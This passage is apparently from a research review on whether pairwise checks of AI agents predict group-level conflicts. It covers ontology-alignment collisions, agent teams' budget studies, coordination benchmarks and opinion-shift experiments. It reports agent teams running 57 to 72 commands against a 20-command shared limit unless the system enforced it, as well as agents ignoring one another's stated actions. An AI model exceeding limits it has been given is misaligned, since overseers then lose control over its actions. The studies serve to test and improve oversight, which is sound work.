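The repeats matter because language models behave erratically. Reid and colleagues note that small changes in wording can alter a model's behaviour, and that in many settings consistent success over repeated trials matters more than success under given conditions.

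If each test is run only once, ordinary clashes between two agents can look like a group effect. Suppose each of three pairs fails in 10% of runs, independently. The group would then fail in 27% of runs (1 − 0.9³) even if no conflict needs all three agents. A few clean runs per pair don't rule this out. A pair that passes five runs out of five could still have a true failure rate of up to 45%, at the 95% confidence level. It takes 59 clean runs to bring this limit down to 5%, and three pairs with a 5% failure rate could still make the group fail about 14% of the time.

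A sharp conflict is easier to establish. If a group fails all five of its runs and a pair passes all five of its own, the probability of getting that split by chance is 1 in 252.

### Collisions that no pair reveals

The clearest evidence of conflicts that pairwise checks miss comes from attempts to match technical vocabularies. An ontology is a formal list of the kinds of things in some subject, such as "author" or "review". An alignment links the entries of two ontologies that mean the same thing. In a public evaluation campaign held every year, programs align seven ontologies about academic conferences, two at a time. Heng examined the results for entries that become confused only when someone combines the alignments.

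One such collision, which appeared in the output of five programs, involves an ontology called sigkdd. It has an entry for authors and a narrower one for authors of papers. The collision could arise as follows, with invented names for the entries in the other two ontologies:

1. The alignment of sigkdd with a second ontology links "Author" to "Writer".
2. The alignment of the second ontology with a third links "Writer" to "Contributor".
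3. The alignment of the third ontology with sigkdd links "Contributor" to "Author_of_paper".
4. Anyone who follows all three links concludes that "Author" and "Author_of_paper" are the same entry.

Each alignment links an entry to only one other, so each looks fine alone. Together they erase a distinction in sigkdd, and a program using the combined data might treat someone who wrote only a tutorial as the author of a paper. Removing any one of the links would break the chain. The faulty loop of unit conversions fails in the same way, but this failure appeared in the output of real programs.

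Of 45 complete networks of ontology alignments from 2018 to 2024, 23 (51%, with a 95% confidence interval of 37% to 65%) contained at least one collision that no pairwise check could detect. In 2025, the networks from five of seven programs contained such collisions. Checking three ontologies at a time would have caught 78% of the 2025 collisions, and catching the rest would have required checking longer chains.

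That 78% depends on which ontologies the programs compare. In a separate simulation, Heng planted errors in 20 networks, including rings and grids with few or no triangles. Checking loops of three caught 18.3% of the errors, and checking loops of up to six caught 66.2%. The check that starts from a tree of links needs less computation and caught all 600 errors.

A collision warns of a possible mistake but doesn't prove one, because two entries in one ontology might mean the same thing. Still, the links involved look suspect. In 2025, 41.7% of them were missing from the human-made answer list, compared with 27.0% of the other links. The list is incomplete, so some links missing from it may still be correct.

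#### Agents that see one pair each

Heng ran a second study with a language model, gpt-6-sol, because the matching programs were not teams of AI agents. The study used 40 tasks built from real alignments that contained a hidden collision, plus 20 tasks without one. In one version, a single agent saw all the candidate links and chose which to keep. In the other, a separate agent chose links for each pair of ontologies, seeing only that pair, and a program merged the agents' choices.

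| Version | Tasks with a collision left, of 40 | Accuracy (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| One agent sees everything | 0 | 0.803 |
| One agent per pair, no check | 9 | 0.796 |
| One agent per pair, pairwise check | 9 | 0.796 |
| One agent per pair, check of the whole network | 0 | 0.774 |

F1 is a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of chosen links that are correct with the share of correct links that the agents chose. The pairwise check flagged nothing, while the network check flagged all nine collisions and raised no false alarms on the 20 clean tasks.

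During the repair, the system reported each collision to every agent with a link in the chain, and each of those agents removed its own link. They removed 47 links to fix nine tasks, although one well-chosen removal per collision would have been enough. The extra removals lowered accuracy from 0.796 to 0.774. A network check therefore also needs a rule for which agent should concede, or several agents may concede when only one needs to.

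Of all the studies here, this one comes closest to showing AI agents that pass every pairwise check and fail as a group. The model and the candidate links stayed the same, and the pairwise check demonstrably passed. But the agents worked separately, without interacting. The 22.5% failure rate also applies only to tasks chosen because they contained a collision, so it doesn't estimate how often agents would create one in ordinary work.

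### A budget that nobody enforced

Heng's budget study used real teams, each with a planner, an executor that runs commands and a verifier that checks the result. The teams worked on tasks from TeamBench, a public benchmark for teams with separate roles. In the task of interest, each team could run at most 20 commands in total.

A first attempt, with 27 runs, mainly exposed a flaw in the test. A program meant to enforce the limit made no difference because it counted a different quantity from the one the benchmark scored. Teams issued between 22 and 67 commands without the program detecting a violation. In the later runs, the program and the scoring counted the same calls.

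| Arrangement | Runs over the limit | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary team | 5 of 5 | Teams used 57 to 72 commands |
| Team that sees the live count | 4 of 5 | The median fell from 70 commands to 29 |
| System refuses command 21 | 0 of 5 | Every run stopped at exactly 20 |
| Separate quotas of 14 and 6 | 0 of 5 | Neither role could use the other's share |

Five runs per arrangement is a small sample, but the differences are large. Chance alone would produce a gap as big as the one between ordinary teams and teams with enforced limits about 0.4% of the time. For teams that could see the count, the figure is 2.4%. Enforcement didn't reduce average progress on the task, which was 0.874 with the limit enforced and 0.860 without.

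The study is good evidence that telling agents about a shared limit is not enough. It does not show that agents can pass pairwise checks and then fail as a group, because nobody ran them in pairs. The quotas suggest that a pair might well have exceeded the limit too. They allotted 14 commands to the executor, 6 to the verifier and none to the planner, so only two of the three agents seem to have been using commands. The office example, in which any two of the three $90 purchases fit within the budget, remains hypothetical.

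### More agents on the same work

Other experiments vary the number of agents. In *CooperBench*, Khatua, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave each agent a change to make to the same program. The agents worked on separate copies and could send each other messages. A run succeeded if their work could be merged and passed the tests for every change. In a small experiment with 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four.

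The agents failed at coordination, though this looks like the kind of group failure that pairwise checks would miss. Programmers had shown before the experiment that the changes in each set were compatible by writing a single version of the code that contained them all and passed all their tests. The agents often failed to coordinate even in pairs. In 42% of 50 failed two-agent runs that the researchers read closely, one agent had clearly said what it was doing and the other carried on as if it hadn't.

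Clashes between two agents could account for the decline. This calculation assumes that each extra agent brings one extra change. If agents failed only through independent mistakes, the 68.6% success rate for two agents would imply about 83% for each. If they failed only through independent clashes within pairs, each pair would succeed 68.6% of the time, and four agents form six pairs.

| Agents | Observed success | Predicted from separate agents | Predicted from separate pairs |
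|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 68.6% | 68.6% | 68.6% |
| 3 | 46.5% | 56.8% | 32.3% |
| 4 | 30.0% | 47.1% | 10.4% |

The observed rates lie between the two predictions. A mixture of individual mistakes and clashes between pairs would fit them, even without any problem that requires three agents. The benchmark also used models from 2025, and newer ones may coordinate better.

In other experiments, larger groups did as well as smaller ones or better. Heng reanalysed published TeamBench results for six models on 28 tasks, comparing teams of three with teams of two that lacked one of the roles. The pass rate was 11 to 14 percentage points lower without the planner and 11 to 12 points lower without the verifier, probably because each role had information or permissions that the others lacked. The full teams also used more computing, which could explain part of the gap.

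*From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus* (2026) compares groups of three and five agents that discussed the Wason task, a logic puzzle. Average final scores were 0.789 for groups of three and 0.798 for groups of five, a difference that could be due to chance. Agents that began with a wrong answer corrected themselves slightly more often in the larger groups (38.7% of cases, against 35.1%). This may be because the larger groups had longer discussions. However, the puzzle has one correct answer that suits every agent, so the agents had nothing to reconcile once they found it.

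Adding agents doesn't help if none of them can see the relevant fact. In another of Heng's studies, a model had to identify the latest version of a setting from a log whose last entry was hidden, which left three equally likely answers. A single agent got between 12 and 17 of the 40 tasks right, depending on how long it reasoned. A planner and a verifier working together got 13. Stating the missing fact in one sentence raised the score to 40. Agents that discuss their plans have the same problem if a shared limit isn't on any agent's card or in any agent's instructions.

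### Same pairs, different meetings

An experiment can isolate the effect of a group by keeping the contact between every pair constant and changing only the size of the meetings. Gu, Cao and Zhu did this in *Same Contacts, Different Rooms* (2026) with six copies of a small language model. Each copy had a position on a debate topic, such as school uniforms, and an argument for it. At each meeting, the copies read one another's arguments and reported how much they now supported the motion.

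In the basic schedule, the six members met in groups of three, 40 times in all. The "resize" schedule replaced 20 of these meetings with six meetings of five members. The "regroup" schedule kept all the meetings at three members but changed who attended together. Every pair of members met the same number of times in all three schedules.

Resizing typically moved the group's average support by 4.36 percentage points, and regrouping moved it by 2.59. Resizing had the larger effect in all six models tested and in 81 of the 84 combinations of model and topic. Larger meetings also strengthened the initial majority by 1.72 points on average. In a simpler test, five members met either all together or in every possible group of three, and the results typically differed by 7 to 21 points, depending on the model.

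Gu and colleagues also measured how much each member influenced another when the two were alone, then tried to predict the group results from those measurements. Adding up the influences usually gave predictions that were far too high. By their estimate, four other members had only 1.16 to 1.28 times the influence of two. A rule that allowed for this and treated each meeting separately explained 76% of the regrouping effect for the best-predicted model. But for two models, none of the rules predicted the effect of resizing groups better than assuming no change.

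Pairwise measurements were useful for some models and nearly useless for others, which is a reason to test a prediction on the actual model before relying on it. The experiment is well controlled and covers 161,280 combinations of members, positions, models and topics. However, it measured opinions after a single round of reading and set no requirement that a group could violate, so a shift of four points is not a conflict.

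#### When two agents settle on a word and a large group does not

Groups can also behave unexpectedly when their members only meet in pairs. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2025) studies a game in which two randomly chosen agents each pick one of two words and score points if they match. Each agent remembers its latest encounters. The researchers recorded how four language models choose after every possible history, then used those records to simulate groups of different sizes, with 1,000 runs for each setting.

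How well a test with two agents predicted the behavior of a larger group depended on the model and the words. With the words "short" and "tall", two agents running on the model Llama settled on the same word in every run, and so did larger groups. With the model Qwen and one pair of words, the outcome varied in groups of fewer than about 10,000 agents. Llama agents given "straight" and "gay" individually preferred "straight", and a test with two agents would have predicted that word, but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay".

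With "old" and "young", and with "less" and "more", small Llama groups always settled on one word, while large ones increasingly failed to settle at all. These tests were repeated many times, and they show that agents can agree in pairs but fail to agree in a large group. The opposite also happened with "husband" and "wife", where a few small Qwen groups never agreed but larger ones did.

In both results, every agent could use either word, so agreement was always possible. The failure came from how choices spread through the group, not from a three-way conflict like the one in the delivery example. It would still matter to an owner who needed hundreds of agents to follow one convention.

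*Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) studies only groups of 20 to 500 agents. The majority's influence stayed about the same or grew slightly as groups got bigger. This is a reason not to assume that a large population will average out its members' biases, but without results for pairs, the study can't show what pairwise checks would have missed.

### What agents do once a conflict is in front of them

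Missing a conflict before work starts would matter less if agents could resolve it when they ran into it. *CLASHarness* (Lai, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 15 models do this, using 600 rounds of simulated office and technical work. In a typical round, another agent relies on old data to report that new software is running well and urges everyone to send customers to it, but a live dashboard shows that the software is failing. The model being tested has to check the dashboard, reverse the change and hand over the work properly.

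The best model, GPT-6 Astra, completed 28.7% of the rounds. It did much of the work in the others, and on average satisfied 66.8% of the individual checks. Every model had trouble with the final steps, such as releasing a locked file or passing a task to another agent, and even the strongest failed more than 58% of them. An agent that settles one conflict but doesn't release a file can create a new conflict for the other agents.

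Models found it harder to fix a conflict than to investigate one. In the scenarios designed to test this difference, they passed 28.1% of the rounds that needed only an investigation and 11.0% of those that also required them to change something. In control scenarios without this difference, the pass rates were about equal. Having to act lowered the pass rate by an estimated 18 percentage points, though with only 20 scenarios the result falls just short of the usual standard for statistical significance (p = 0.052).

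Some of the failures may be due to the benchmark's usual limit of 20 steps. One model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, completed 12.8% of rounds with 20 steps and 29.2% with 40. Even so, the results are a reason to look for conflicts before a job starts rather than rely on agents to resolve them during it.

CLASHarness does not test whether pairwise checks predict group behaviour. Only one agent is live in each round, and the others are recorded messages and files. The number of agents is not an experimental variable, and there are no conflict-free rounds for comparison. The instructions also state that the claims contradict each other, so a good score would not show that the model can notice a conflict unprompted. The 28.7% figure is the rate of successful repair and does not measure how often conflicts arise.

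Agents may also fail to notice that an earlier check is out of date. Heng tested this in simulated telephone support, where a customer controls the phone and an assistant controls the account. In ten runs, a figure on the account changed after the assistant had read it, and ordinary checks of the assistant's actions let it proceed on the old figure every time. In another 15 runs, something undid a change the assistant had made. With ordinary checks, the error remained in 14 runs. When a monitoring program sent a notice, the assistant redid the change in all 15.

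Heng introduced these failures on purpose, so they don't show how often records change during real work. But they involve only two parties, so even a correct pairwise check needs repeating when the facts behind it change. For alignment cards, such changes would include any edit to a card after the comparison.

### Values in behaviour and values on cards

*Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues, 2025) reports the experiment most closely related to values. Six language models rated moral dilemmas, such as whether it is acceptable to push one person to their death to save five, on a scale from 1 to 7. Each model answered alone, then discussed the dilemmas with one or two copies of itself for six rounds.

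In dilemmas that involved harming someone directly, the models' answers were more accepting of the harm after a group discussion than when they answered alone. This shift did not differ significantly between pairs and groups of three (p = 0.27), and the estimate was slightly larger for pairs, so testing two agents would have given a fair idea of what three would do.

GPT-4.1 was a possible exception, because its shift was statistically significant only in groups of three. This is limited evidence, because a result can reach significance in one condition and narrowly miss it in another even when the two do not really differ, and Keshmirian and colleagues do not report a direct comparison for that model.

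The members of each group were copies of one model, so they did not start with different values that might conflict. However, the results suggest that if a developer writes an alignment card after testing an agent alone, the card may misdescribe the judgements the agent makes when it is with other agents. This problem arises with as few as two agents, and comparing their cards would not reveal it.

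*Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* (2026) cites work by Sakamoto and colleagues (2025), who found that agents with similar values in their assigned personalities developed more trust and closeness. This finding is about how well agents get on, not whether they can complete a task without breaking one another's limits.

None of the studies described here compared agents' declared values, confirmed that every pair was compatible and then ran the whole group. They tested shared budgets, code changes, file access, opinions, word choices and links between data. The evidence that declared values can produce a three-way conflict still consists of constructed examples, such as the insurer's three agents.

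Testing that example would take only 295 runs, with 59 for each of the three pairs, 59 for the full group and 59 for the version with a slow agent. Before the runs, the researcher would have to write the cards and confirm that a comparison function passes all three pairs. Otherwise the experiment would test the agents' behaviour but not whether their cards predicted it.
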